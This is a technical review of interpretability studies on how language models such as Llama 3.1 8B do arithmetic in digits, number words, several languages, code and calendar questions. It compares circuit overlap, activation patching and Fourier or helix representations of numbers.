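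The highest overlap we could expect is harder to estimate, because the study doesn't compare two circuits found on separate samples of sums in digits. Circuits made of single neurons can be unstable even within one task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found a circuit for each of 1,000 examples in six tasks, one of them addition. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only 3.9% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 88.6% for heads and whole MLPs. Averaging scores over 2,000 problems should give a steadier result, but 0.145 may still be closer to the highest possible overlap than it looks.

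The correlations across models are based on 13 data points, and several of the models belong to the same family. A standard calculation gives 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.34 to 0.92 for English and −0.11 to 0.81 for Italian, so there is little basis for saying the relationship is weaker in Italian.

The results for single problems are the most useful because they compare problems within one model and one format. The correlation is modest, at 0.38, which corresponds to about 14% of the variation in whether answers are right.

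Loading is a linear estimate, so the researchers also ran the actual intervention in all 13 models. They gave each model the flipped prompt, replaced the activations of the numeric circuit's neurons with those from the original prompt, and measured how much of the preference for the original answer returned. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, the patch restored more of this preference on problems the model had answered correctly than on those it had answered incorrectly, and the difference was significant in 32. Random neurons from the same layers gave much weaker correlations.

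In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit found on any of the four formats predicted success in all of them. De Varda and colleagues found each circuit on a new sample of problems in one format, 80% of which the model had answered correctly. The correlations were 0.30 to 0.38 from digits to words, 0.26 to 0.28 from words to digits, and 0.30 to 0.53 among the three languages. They take this as a sign that all four formats draw on a shared arithmetic circuit to different degrees. Digits are still the practical choice for finding a circuit because they are the only format in which models reliably give enough correct answers.

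### Other ways to predict errors

If the aim is only to predict errors, there are simpler signals. De Varda and colleagues compared loading with four of them in Llama 3.1 8B. Two were probes, simple classifiers trained on 2,000 problems written in digits to predict from the model's activations whether its answer would be right. The other two were the average log-probability of the model's answer and the entropy just before it answers, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

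They put all five into one regression and divided up the variation it explained. Loading remained a significant predictor in every language and did at least as well as either probe. Entropy was about as good in English and clearly better in the other two languages:

| Format | Variation explained by loading | By entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

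Computing entropy takes one run of the model and doesn't require a circuit. The case for loading is that it connects an error to particular parts of the model and adds information that entropy doesn't provide.

The comparison with probes may depend on how much the format changes. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, trained similar error detectors on three-digit additions in Gemma 2 2B and applied them to worked solutions of word problems. The detectors were right about 85% of the time, nearly as often as ones trained on the worked solutions. But each step in those solutions was still an equation in digits. De Varda and colleagues tested their probes on numbers written in another form, which is probably a harder test.

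A signal taken from a model's circuits can also fail to transfer. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes a classifier that predicts reasoning errors from the pattern of influences between a model's internal features. Trained and tested on arithmetic expressions, it scored 92.5 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The same classifier scored 57.0 on steps from school word problems, below a method that used only the model's outputs. Loading involves no training on errors, so it might transfer better, but de Varda and colleagues didn't test it on word problems.

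### Low loading and high loading

When loading is low, the models almost never give the right answer. Accuracy rises with loading, but so does uncertainty about the outcome. Guessing "wrong" for every problem in a group is nearly always correct if the models solve only 2% of them, but if they solve half, loading doesn't help predict which ones. De Varda and colleagues conclude that failure can be predicted more confidently than success. In their account, a model that doesn't engage the numeric circuit can't do the sum, but one that does may still misread an operand, for example, or make a mistake when writing out the result in Italian.

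Part of this asymmetry probably arises because the models rarely succeed. Median accuracy in Italian is 6.8%, so predicting failure on every problem would be right 93% of the time for a typical model. The balanced samples from Llama 3.1 8B, where 80% of answers are right, would be a fairer test of whether low loading still means near-certain failure, but the paper gives only correlations for them.

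The intervention tests only whether the circuit is enough to restore an answer, so it also can't show whether a model needs the circuit for sums written in words. To show that, one would have to disable the circuit on such sums that the model gets right and see whether it starts getting them wrong.

### What the correlations leave open

Differences in problem difficulty could explain much of the pattern. A sum with three terms, three-digit operands and a carry may be both harder for the model to answer correctly and less likely to activate the usual neurons strongly, without one causing the other. The regression has no variables for the number of terms, digits or carries. The probes should capture some of this difficulty, since they learned to recognise problems the model gets wrong when they are written in digits, and loading still predicts accuracy when the probes are included. Repeating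 the analysis within groups of equally hard problems would test this more directly.

Low overlap may also be partly a result of poor accuracy, as well as an explanation for it. The numeric circuit comes mostly from prompts the model answers correctly, while the Italian circuit comes mostly from prompts it gets wrong. If failures involve different neurons, a format in which the model fails more often will have a lower overlap, whatever the model does when it succeeds. The balanced samples could help here too, but the paper doesn't report their overlaps.

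Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that the shared neurons compute the same thing in both formats. De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they know which neurons the two formats engage but not what those neurons do. Because the paired prompts differ only in their operators, a neuron can score highly just by registering the operator. A model that understood "più" but added badly could use some of the numeric circuit without using the part that adds.

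Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, predict errors by testing whether the model uses a particular algorithm. One task asks Llama 3 8B Instruct whether a price lies between two others. They copy an intermediate value from a new prompt into several prompts the model has already answered correctly, the same kind of swap used to measure interchange accuracy. If the answers change as the algorithm predicts, they expect the model to be right on the new prompt. When they changed the currency format, this method scored 0.86, where 0.5 is chance, while confidence scores and an ordinary probe reached at most 0.63. It did best on eight of ten such shifts across five tasks.

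None of those tasks is addition, and unlike loading, the method needs a good hypothesis about the algorithm. For sums, one could test whether the units digit or a carry found in "44 + 22 =" has the same effect when it comes from "forty-four plus twenty-two". A matching effect would be much better evidence of a shared computation than a count of shared neurons.

### Stability within sums in digits

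Circuits can vary a good deal before the format changes at all. Alan Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, compares them across kinds of addition, all written as "a + b = ". Sun skips the step of choosing a top 1% and gives every connection $e$ a score for each subtask $s$:

$$c_s(e) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim s}\big[L(f_{-e}(x),y) - L(f(x),y)\big]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $f_{-e}$ is the model with that connection ablated, and $L$ measures its error. Stability is the average similarity between the scores for two subtasks drawn at random:

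$$\text{stability} = \mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\big[\rho(c_s, c_{s'})\big]$$

where $\rho$ is Spearman's correlation, which compares how two subtasks rank the connections. It is 1 if the ranking is identical. A model counts as stable at a chosen level if its score exceeds that level for every way of dividing the task that the researcher considers.

Sun divided addition in Gemma 2 2B into 64 subtasks, one for each combination of operand lengths from one to eight digits. Linking subtasks whose scores correlated by at least 0.6 produced roughly five families. Sums with a longer first number fell into one family and sums with a longer second number into another. Gemma answered 70% of sums correctly when a six-digit number came before a two-digit one, but 47% when the order was reversed. A model with a general method for addition should treat both orders alike, since they give the same result.

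Sun argues that this instability can predict where a model will fail to generalise. The evidence is suggestive, but Sun compares the families with a grid of accuracies and gives no figure for how well stability predicts accuracy across the 64 subtasks. The number of families also depends on the threshold. At 0.4 there is only one, which Sun takes as a sign that all the subtasks share some machinery. Subtasks in the same family can also differ in accuracy. Among sums whose operands have the same length, accuracy falls from 95% with one digit to 22% with eight. Sun fits a smooth curve to that decline almost perfectly, but the curve has three adjustable parameters and only eight points to fit.

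De Varda and colleagues' numeric circuit is an average over problems with different numbers of digits and terms. Sun's result matters here because, if circuits already differ between such problems when they are written in numerals, some of the variation in loading may reflect the kind of sum rather than the change from numerals to words.

### Two different pictures of number words

In de Varda and colleagues' study, switching from digits to English words cuts median accuracy by more than half, and the circuits for the two formats share few neurons. The switch appears to do little harm in Kisako and colleagues' study, where the circuit found on digits in Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.48 on sums in words, against 0.51 for the circuit found on words. Both studies include this model, but they differ in most other respects.

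| | De Varda and colleagues | Kisako and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | two or three terms; plus and minus; operands of two or three digits | three terms; also multiplication; first operand up to 20, others up to 50 |
| Prompt | a solved example, then the sum | "The answer to … is" |
| Scored as correct | the full answer | the first token of the answer |
| Llama 3.1 8B on digits | about 97% | 96.0% |
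| Llama 3.1 8B on words | 17–38%, depending on the language | 85.2% |
| Comparison prompt | same numbers, opposite signs | a different expression |
| Parts counted | single MLP neurons at the final token | connections between heads and whole MLPs |

No study changes these factors one at a time, so any explanation of the gap in accuracy is an inference. The gap probably comes largely from the size of the numbers and the scoring. Llama reads 347 as one token in digits, but in words it has to assemble the number from several tokens and then write an answer that may be just as long. Kisako and colleagues' smaller numbers make both steps easier, and scoring only the first token of the answer makes the writing step easier still. The different prompts may also matter, though it is hard to guess in which direction.

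The gap between the circuits seems to depend more on what each study counts. Two formats can use the same MLP but different neurons inside it, for instance if some neurons favour "66" and others "sixty". That difference shows up only when neurons are counted individually. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* likewise found that circuits of heads and MLPs overlapped heavily even for unrelated tasks, while circuits of neurons overlapped only for closely related ones. Kisako and colleagues' comparison prompts also change the numbers, so their circuits should include the route that carries operands to the final token. De Varda and colleagues' prompts largely leave that route out. If digits and words share it, Kisako and colleagues' circuits will look more alike.

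Circuits that overlap little can still transfer, as the grids of circuits and formats showed. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which models copy a token from earlier in the prompt. Circuits found with common and rare tokens had different connections, yet each worked on the other's prompts. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

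Accuracy may still affect the circuits, but results from Kisako and colleagues' other models suggest that it isn't the only factor. Qwen3-1.7B gets the first token right on only 45.4% of sums written in words, yet the circuit found on digits still scores 0.49 on them, against 0.56 for the circuit found on words. In Gemma 2 2B, where accuracy is about as low, the corresponding scores are 0.36 and 0.31, both too low to conclude much from.

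The two studies are compatible if a model that correctly solves a sum written in words does so largely with the parts it uses for digits, and if long number words often keep it from using those parts. One could test this by running Kisako and colleagues' digits circuit on de Varda and colleagues' English problems, separately for those the model gets right and those it gets wrong.

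## Moving internal activations from one format to another

Moving activations between prompts tests for a shared calculation more directly than de Varda and colleagues' correlations do. If a model solves a sum written as a Python program but gets it wrong when it is written as "42+20=", a researcher can copy activations from the Python prompt into the symbolic one and see whether the answer changes to 62.

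In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (July 2026), Naganna, Sijan and Kalita copied activations from prompts in one format into failed prompts in another. Copying the activations of about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions. They conclude that a model failing in one format mostly has the right circuit in the wrong state. That may be true, but the prompts they copied from had the same answers as the failed ones, so the copied activations could have supplied the finished answer without restarting any calculation.

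### Neurons shared by symbols, stories and code

The study covers three base models (Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.2 1B) and all four arithmetic operators, with answers from 0 to 999. Each problem is written as a symbolic expression, a word problem or a Python program. In the 8B model, Naganna and colleagues ranked the MLP neurons at the final token from layer 16 onwards, using attribution patching and then activation patching. They did this separately for each format, using only prompts the model had answered correctly, and kept the neurons that ranked near the top in all three formats.

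The three lists overlap most when they contain about 50–100 neurons per layer and less when they are longer, so the formats share more of the most important neurons than of the minor ones. The researchers went on to classify the shared set for addition, which has 784 neurons, about a third of 1% of the neurons in those layers.

They tested the shared neurons in two ways. The keep-only test left the shared neurons intact and replaced each of the remaining late MLP neurons with its average activation. With 100–500 shared neurons per layer, faithfulness for addition and subtraction came close to the full model's. For multiplication and division, it rose more gradually as more neurons were kept. The knockout test replaced only the shared neurons with their average activations, and faithfulness fell quickly. Random sets of the same size did much worse in the keep-only test and had little effect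 in the knockout test.

The keep-only test is the best evidence in the study that the formats share a calculation. In Llama 3 8B, the operands reach the final token only around layers 15 and 16, so most of the calculation should happen in the late MLPs, where only the shared neurons still work normally. The test also prevents an answer from being carried over from another prompt. However, the untouched attention heads might still contribute, and the score measures how strongly the model favours the right answer rather than how often it gives that answer.

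Naganna and colleagues also trained probes to read the answer from the residual stream at the final token. They define the onset of computation as the first layer where a probe is right more than half the time, which is far above chance with almost 1,000 possible answers. Within each model, the onset was the same for all three formats: layer 19 in the 8B model, 18 in the 3B and 14 in the 1B. This shows only that the answer becomes readable at the same depth in each format, since different calculations could finish at the same layer.

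An answer can be readable in a model's internal states before the model is ready to output it. When Mamidanna and colleagues converted Llama 3 8B's internal states directly into words, without training a probe, the right answer to symbolic sums was regularly among the top three only from about layer 24. Some of the neurons between layers 19 and 24 may therefore be turning a result the model already has into a form it can output. Different formats could share those neurons even if the model reached the result differently in each.

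### Same neurons, partly different roles

Naganna and colleagues used Nikankin and colleagues' heuristic types to find out what the shared neurons respond to. They grouped these types into families, such as "result range" or "operand pattern", and compared each neuron's families across the three formats.

Suppose a neuron has the families "result pattern" and "result modulo" in symbols and code, and those two plus "operand range" in word problems. It fails the strict test, which requires identical families in all three formats, but scores well on the looser measures. Its Jaccard similarity is 1 for symbols and code and 2/3 for each of the other two pairs, averaging 0.78, and its three-way similarity is 2/3.

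| Operator | Identical families in all formats | Same, with shuffled labels | Average pairwise similarity | Three-way similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 53.9% | 5.2% | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Subtraction | 23.5% | 0.9% | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Multiplication | 20.1% | 2.4% | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Division | 24.8% | 2.1% | 0.67 | 0.54 |

On average, only 30.6% of the neurons keep exactly the same families, though this is far more than chance would produce. The averages of 0.75 and 0.64 on the looser measures suggest that most neurons change only some of their labels.

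The looser figures have a high floor, though. For multiplication, shuffling the labels still gives a pairwise similarity of 0.57, against an observed 0.76, because many neurons have several common labels. For addition, the same permutation test gives 0.32 for shuffled labels and 0.70 for the real ones. (The table above has 0.83 for addition. The study doesn't explain the difference, but the two figures agree for multiplication, where every shared neuron has a label, so they probably treat unlabelled neurons differently.)

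Even the strict test doesn't compare the details of a heuristic. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 in symbols and between 600 and 700 in code counts as a "result range" neuron in both. The study therefore shows that many neurons keep the same kind of role, but not that they respond to the same numbers.

The labels for addition in the 8B model can be added up by what they concern:

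| What the label concerns | Symbols | Python | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result | 1,813 | 1,823 | 1,759 |
| One operand | 406 | 334 | 489 |
| Both operands | 85 | 101 | 105 |

Between 75% and 81% of the labels concern the result, and their number hardly changes with the format. The number of labels for single operands varies more, from 334 in Python to 489 in word problems. These totals don't show which neurons changed, but they are consistent with the formats sharing the neurons that represent the result more fully than those that respond to the operands.

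### Repairing failed sums

Naganna and colleagues took calculations that the model got right as a program or word problem but wrong in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected over 97% of the additions and subtractions and 80–85% of the multiplications, whichever format the activations came from. For division, activations from word problems corrected about 90% of the errors, while those from programs gave less consistent results. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none of the errors.

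Both reported directions move activations into symbolic prompts. This makes sense for these models, which often do better in code. The 8B model solves 96.9% of multiplications in Python, 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% in word problems, and the gap between code and symbols is wider in the 1B model (73.3% and 21.0%). But because the activations were moved into symbolic prompts, the 97% figure doesn't show that activations from "42+20=" could correct the model's answer to a word problem it got wrong. That direction matters most for a mechanism found on symbols.

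The study doesn't report how many additions failed. There may be few failures to repair, since Llama 3 8B gets about 96% of "A+B=" prompts right in Mamidanna and colleagues' test. Many of the failures could also be near misses, since Nikankin and colleagues found that heuristic neurons push only slightly less towards the correct answer on prompts the model gets wrong than on those it gets right. If they are near misses, a modest push towards 62 might be enough to fix a typical failed addition.

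When the activations copied into symbolic division prompts came from programs, copying more neurons eventually made the repairs less successful. Naganna and colleagues suggest that the larger sets include neurons whose activations are specific to code and interfere with the symbolic prompt. If so, the model uses the same neurons for both formats, but their activations aren't fully interchangeable.

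### Delivering an answer or restarting a calculation

A matched donor has the right operands, operation and answer, and copying any of these could repair the failed prompt. The table shows the predicted answer to a failed "42+20=" for the matched donor and two mismatched ones.

| What the patch carries | Donor 42 + 20 | Donor 57 + 31 | Donor 95 − 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finished answer | 62 | 88 | 87 |
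| The operands | 62 | 88 | 103 |
| The operation | 62 | 62 | 22 |
| Only a general push to calculate | 62 | 62 | 62 |

Only the third donor, which also changes the operator, separates all four.

Shan's summary of the study lists donors with the same operator but different operands among its conditions. Naganna and colleagues report how often matched donors and random neurons repaired the failures, but they give no result for these mismatched donors in their results, figure captions or appendices. The random-neuron results show that it matters which neurons the researchers copy, but not what those neurons carry.

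There is good reason to suspect that they carry the answer, since most of their labels concern the result and the patch covers layers well beyond the point where a probe can read the answer. When Cheng and colleagues patched the final token's whole state, the patch also transferred the donor's answer by layer 18. Naganna and colleagues copied far fewer activations, but in many layers at once.

A further control would use a donor prompt with the same answer but a different calculation, such as 70 − 8 for the failed "42+20=". *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) recommends this control for any claim that a patch transfers a computation, and requires the original patch to have a larger effect than the control. If 70 − 8 repaired the sum as often as 42 + 20 did, the patch would mainly be supplying the answer, 62, rather than transferring the addition.

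A patched model can output the donor's answer without copying it. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) moved activations between runs of a language model. In the first test, the donor's own answer was the same as the answer the model would reach by combining the donor's information with the target's. The output matched the donor's in 316–380 of 512 cases per run, which could reflect either copying or combining. The paper then examined 1,994 cases in which the donor's output differed from both the combined answer and the model's original output. The model gave the combined answer in 1,969 of these and the donor's in 12.

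The depth of the patch also matters. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) gives each prompt its own randomly generated table of rules and tests whether the model applies the target's table to a value from the donor. If it does, its answer will be one that appears nowhere in the donor's prompt. The test was informative in layers 36–42, but patches in deeper layers just brought in the donor's answer.

Patching an intermediate value after the model has formed its answer can also give a false negative. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) tests whether Ouro, a model that passes repeatedly through the same layers, uses an intermediate value a + b. Patching that value produced the predicted digit in only 1.7% of pairs. But the final answer was already easy to read from the model's state at the time of the patch, so it could have overridden the patch even if the model had used a + b earlier. Tests with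 mismatched donors would therefore be most useful if they patched several depths separately, starting with the shared neurons in layers 16–18.

Even if the repair delivers answers, it would still show that the formats share a way of representing results. The model would use the same neurons to favour 62 in stories, programs and symbols, which is a form of transfer. The claim that it also computes 62 in the same way across these formats would then depend mainly on the keep-only test and on how well the neurons keep their roles.

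### Moving an operation without an answer

Cheng and colleagues used donor word problems with letters in place of numbers, so there was no numerical answer to copy. In one, someone owns x stuffed animals and gives away y, so the answer is x − y. The researchers copied the final token's state at a single layer from this problem into an addition problem about 5 and 3. If the patch carries subtraction, the model's answer should shift from 8 towards 2.

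The probability of 2 rose from layer 13, overtook that of 8 at layer 15, and then declined. Since the donor does not contain 5, 3 or 2, the model must have applied the donor's operation to the target's own numbers. The result was almost the same whether the two stories had similar or unrelated wording. Multiplication and division also transferred into addition problems. Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B showed the same pattern at later layers.

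This is much cleaner evidence than the repair experiment, but of a different kind of transfer. It shows that the model represents the choice of operation in a way that carries over between stories, and from letters to numbers. Because both prompts are word problems, it doesn't show that the model gets from 5 and 3 to 2 by the same steps it uses for "5-3=". Cheng and colleagues report average log-probabilities, so it is unclear how often the patch changed the answer.

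They separate choosing the operation from carrying it out because models can fail at either. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 on school problems in four versions:

- the original problem;
- the bare expression, such as 12 × (50/60), which the model has to evaluate;
- the original problem, but asking for the expression instead of the answer;
- the same with letters in place of the numbers.

When the models had to answer immediately on GSM8K, whose problems take two to eight steps, they were better at writing the expression than at evaluating it. Letting Llama 3 8B reason step by step raised its accuracy by 64.8 percentage points on evaluating expressions, but by only 11.0 on writing them with letters. On problems that need a single operation, however, evaluation was easy, and even the 1B and 3B Llama models were often better at evaluating the expression than at writing it.

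A model's failure on a word problem is thus poor evidence that it uses a different arithmetic circuit for word problems. The model may have found the right expression for a multi-step problem but been unable to calculate it, even when written in symbols. It may also have failed a one-step problem because it never identified which calculation to do.

### Why the all-for-one subgraph can still fail

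Naganna and colleagues find shared neurons for stories and code in Llama 3 8B, although AF1 failed almost completely on both in the same model. The results are compatible because AF1 alters the early layers and attention, which Naganna and colleagues leave intact.

AF1 contains the whole shared circuit, because it keeps every MLP neuron at the final token from layer 15 onwards. The neurons that Naganna and colleagues identified are therefore still present when AF1 fails on the cookie story. If the full model uses those neurons to solve the story, the failure must come from the inputs they receive in AF1.

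In Cheng and colleagues' word problems, the MLPs begin the calculation around layer 18, after the operation and the operands have reached the final token. (Cheng and colleagues used the instruction-tuned model, while the other two studies used the base model.) Nearly all the neurons in the form-invariance study belong to this calculation stage. The formats could share this stage but differ in which tokens hold the operands and which attention heads collect them. Naganna and colleagues leave for future work whether the formats also share this routing.

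The components that AF1 lacks may deliver the numbers or interpret the text, but there is no sign that they do the arithmetic. Recording the shared neurons while AF1 processes the cookie story would test this. If John's 42 never reaches these neurons, the ones that normally respond to an operand of 42 should stay inactive. If they respond normally and the answer is still wrong, the late stage is less independent of format than the keep-only test suggests.

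### From numbers to letters

Activations that encode an operation can also encode the prompt's format. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied function vectors, which are sums of the outputs of a few attention heads. Adding one to the model's activations on a prompt can make the model perform a task such as giving antonyms. For the same task, the vectors from open-ended prompts and those from multiple-choice prompts pointed in almost unrelated directions.

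In one test, Llama 3.1 70B was given the word "salty", and an antonym vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French prompts favoured the beginnings of French words, and the one from multiple-choice prompts favoured an opening bracket. Vectors from a different set of heads, chosen because they encode a task similarly in all formats, raised the probability of "sweet" in all three cases, but they generally had smaller effects when the formats matched. So a vector can reliably change the answer without encoding the task independently of format.

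Shan's experiment with numbers and letters, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tries to avoid this by moving only the difference between two operations:

$$h_{\text{letters}}(\text{next},\, \pi(x)) + \big[h_{\text{numbers}}(\text{previous},\, x) - h_{\text{numbers}}(\text{next},\, x)\big]$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at the position where the model begins its answer. The map $\pi(x) = (x+5) \bmod 16$ pairs each number with a letter at a different place in the letter sequence, such as 3 with i.

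Shan fixed the list of 36 combinations, the controls and the statistical tests before seeing the second round's data. In the first round, Shan chose layers 20 and 21 under a rule that the layers had to come before patches began to transfer answers, which happened at layer 22. The rule is a precaution against the kind of copying that could explain Naganna and colleagues' repairs.

For the one combination that passed both rounds, the table gives the average over both directions (numbers to letters and letters to numbers). A recovery of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model favors the "previous" answer as strongly as it does when prompted for it.

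| Vector added | Recovery |
|---|---|
| "Next" to "previous", from the other set of symbols | 0.55 |
| A different change of operation, same length | 0.29 |
| Random vectors of the same length | 0.03 |
| No real change (four versions) | 0 |

The results with random vectors show that the shift doesn't come simply from disturbing the activations. But the wrong operation has more than half the effect of the right one, so much of the shift isn't specific to "previous". Recovery depends on the gap between the two answers, so any vector that weakens "next" would increase it. The right operation's advantage over the wrong one was 0.37 from numbers to letters but only 0.16 from letters to numbers.

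A later run with different software reproduced the estimates exactly. It used the same model, layers and prompts, so it is a useful check on the code but not an independent test. On most of the 35 combinations that didn't pass both rounds, the model was too inaccurate for Shan to measure anything, so those failures are not evidence against transfer. The reverse change, from "previous" to "next", is more informative. With the same symbols and wording, it passed the first round but missed the corrected significance threshold in the second (p = 0.097).

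## Reuse of addition in related tasks

Naganna and colleagues copied activations between prompts with the same answer, so their patches may only have transferred that answer. A task that requires a sum but has a different final answer avoids this problem. To answer "What month is six months after August?", a model could add 6 and 8 to get 14, which appears in neither the question nor the answer, February. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B does compute 14 as an intermediate step, largely with neurons it also uses for "6+8=".

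### Numbers as positions on circles

A model could in principle place numbers along a line, like marks on a ruler. Several language models instead seem to rely mostly on circles. A circle with period 10 works like a clock face with ten positions, so 7, 17 and 27 all sit at position 7. Fourier features are the directions in activation space that encode these positions. For a number $n$ and a period $T$, the position is

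$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026) is a plain-language account of the calendar study, several of whose authors work at the company. It uses 17 as an example. The number sits at 1 on the circle with period 2, at 2 on the circle with period 5, at 7 on the circle with period 10, and at 17 on the circle with period 100.

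To add two numbers, a model can add their angles on each circle separately and ignore full turns. For 6 + 8:

| Period | Position of 6 | Position of 8 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 100 | 6 | 8 | 14 |

The three small circles narrow the answer down to 4, 14, 24 and so on, and the large one picks out 14. The large circle would be enough on its own if it were precise, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a little noise could turn 14 into 13 or 15. The circle with period 2 rules out both, because it places odd and even numbers on opposite sides.

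Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They added a straight component that grows with the number, which stretches the circles into a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. For an operand $a$, their formula for the residual stream at its token is

$$h_a \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top}$$

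with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 and a fitted matrix $C$. This describes each number with nine values, although the residual stream in GPT-J has 4,096 dimensions.

To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they patched the fitted vector, instead of the real activation, into a prompt with a different first operand. The fitted vector restored most of what the real activation did. The state at the final token also resembled a helix for $a+b$. They propose that attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, move the operands' helices to the final token, MLPs in layers 14–18 use them to build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert that helix into an answer.

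GPT-J's mistakes are consistent with this explanation. Among its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% are exactly 10 too low and 27.9% are exactly 10 too high. Numbers ten apart occupy the same positions on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so a model that represents the size of the sum only roughly would confuse them.

But Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step in which the MLPs combine two helices into one. The fit at the final token was also weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the calendar study, and they suspect Llama uses additional methods.

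### The helix in other operations

Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested the helix on five other tasks in GPT-J. They patched in the real activation, the helix fit, or a baseline that keeps the nine directions in which the activations vary most, whatever those directions encode. The table gives the largest rise in the right answer's logit at any layer for each type of patch.

| Task | Real activation | Helix | Baseline |
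|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

The helix works best for subtraction, where it recovers 95% of the effect of the real activation, compared with 86% for addition. It recovers only 66% for multiplication, and it does worse than the baseline on multiplication, division and the equation. The model must therefore use information about the number in these three tasks that the helix leaves out. The result for modulo 2 is weak evidence, because even the real activation has a small effect there.

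The researchers fitted a new helix for each task and varied only one number, so their test concerns how GPT-J stores an operand. These scores don't show that it subtracts by the same steps it uses to add.

### Searching for the subspace that holds a value

Feucht and colleagues used "a+b=" and three calendar and clock tasks. These tasks ask which month, weekday or hour on a 24-hour clock falls a given number of steps (the offset) after a starting point. The offset can be as large as two full cycles, such as 24 months.

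The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS) to locate the values the model uses. DAS learns a subspace by copying its contents from one prompt to another and checking the answer. Suppose the subspace should hold the starting month. The donor prompt asks for six months after October, and the target prompt asks for two months after April. If copying the subspace moves only the starting month, the target should become "two months after October", and the answer should change from June to December.

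The method describes the subspace with a matrix $R$, whose $k$ columns are perpendicular directions of length one. It replaces the target's activation $h_t$ with

$$h_t + R\left(R^{\top}h_d - R^{\top}h_t\right)$$

where $h_d$ is the donor's activation. This changes the $k$ coordinates inside the subspace and leaves everything else in the target alone. The model's own weights stay fixed while training adjusts $R$ until the swaps produce the predicted answers as often as possible. The researchers then measure interchange accuracy on pairs they held back.

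They trained separate subspaces for the starting point, the offset and the result, at every layer of the final token. In all four tasks, the picture changed at the MLP in layer 18:

| Task | Starting point, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Result, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| a + b | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

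After the MLP in layer 18, accuracy for the starting month falls by about 80 percentage points and swapping the result starts to work, so this MLP seems to combine the two inputs. The evidence is weaker for "a+b=", where the method never cleanly separated the two operands.

Further patching on weekdays indicates that the offset reaches the final token at layer 15 and that the starting day may arrive as late as layer 18. The all-for-one subgraph cuts the final token off from the other tokens after layer 16. If the starting day does arrive later than that, the subgraph would fail on "three days after Friday", even though the full model completes the calculation with its usual addition neurons. Mamidanna and colleagues did not test calendar questions.

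### A sum the model never outputs

Llama 3.1 8B also represents the months on a circle, with December next to January. It could find the month six months after August by moving six steps around that circle, without computing 8 + 6 = 14.

The model's accuracy suggests that it doesn't add months by moving round a circle. If January is 1, the model answers every question correctly when the sum is at most 12, but only 55% when it is greater than 12. Moving round a circle should be equally easy in both cases. Feucht and colleagues found the circle of months at the month's own token, but couldn't reliably detect it at the final token until layers 22–25, well after layer 18 has combined the inputs.

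The researchers tested this directly by patching between tasks. They copied the result of "6+8=" into a months question, using the subspaces they had found for the results of both tasks. If the model solves the months question by addition, the rest of the network should convert 14 into February. Patching at layer 18 worked at least 40% of the time in each of the three tasks. For months, the success rate was close to the model's normal accuracy on sums of that size. The patched model didn't output "14" in the months or weekdays task, so the later layers converted the number into a month or a day.

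Patching in the opposite direction showed that the result copied from a month prompt contains the sum. Copying the result from "six months after August" into an addition prompt made the model answer 14, which is 8 + 6. Month questions with the same answer produced different numbers if their sums differed, as with sums of 3 and 15, which both correspond to March. The patch never raised the probability of a month.

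The figure for this direction was just over 60%, which includes some cases where the model's top answer was the sum plus 100, such as 114 instead of 14. The patch raised the probability of both numbers. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent a hundreds digit for calendar questions because it never needs one. The circles alone would produce the same confusion, because 100 steps is a whole number of turns on circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, so the model needs something else to distinguish 14 from 114.

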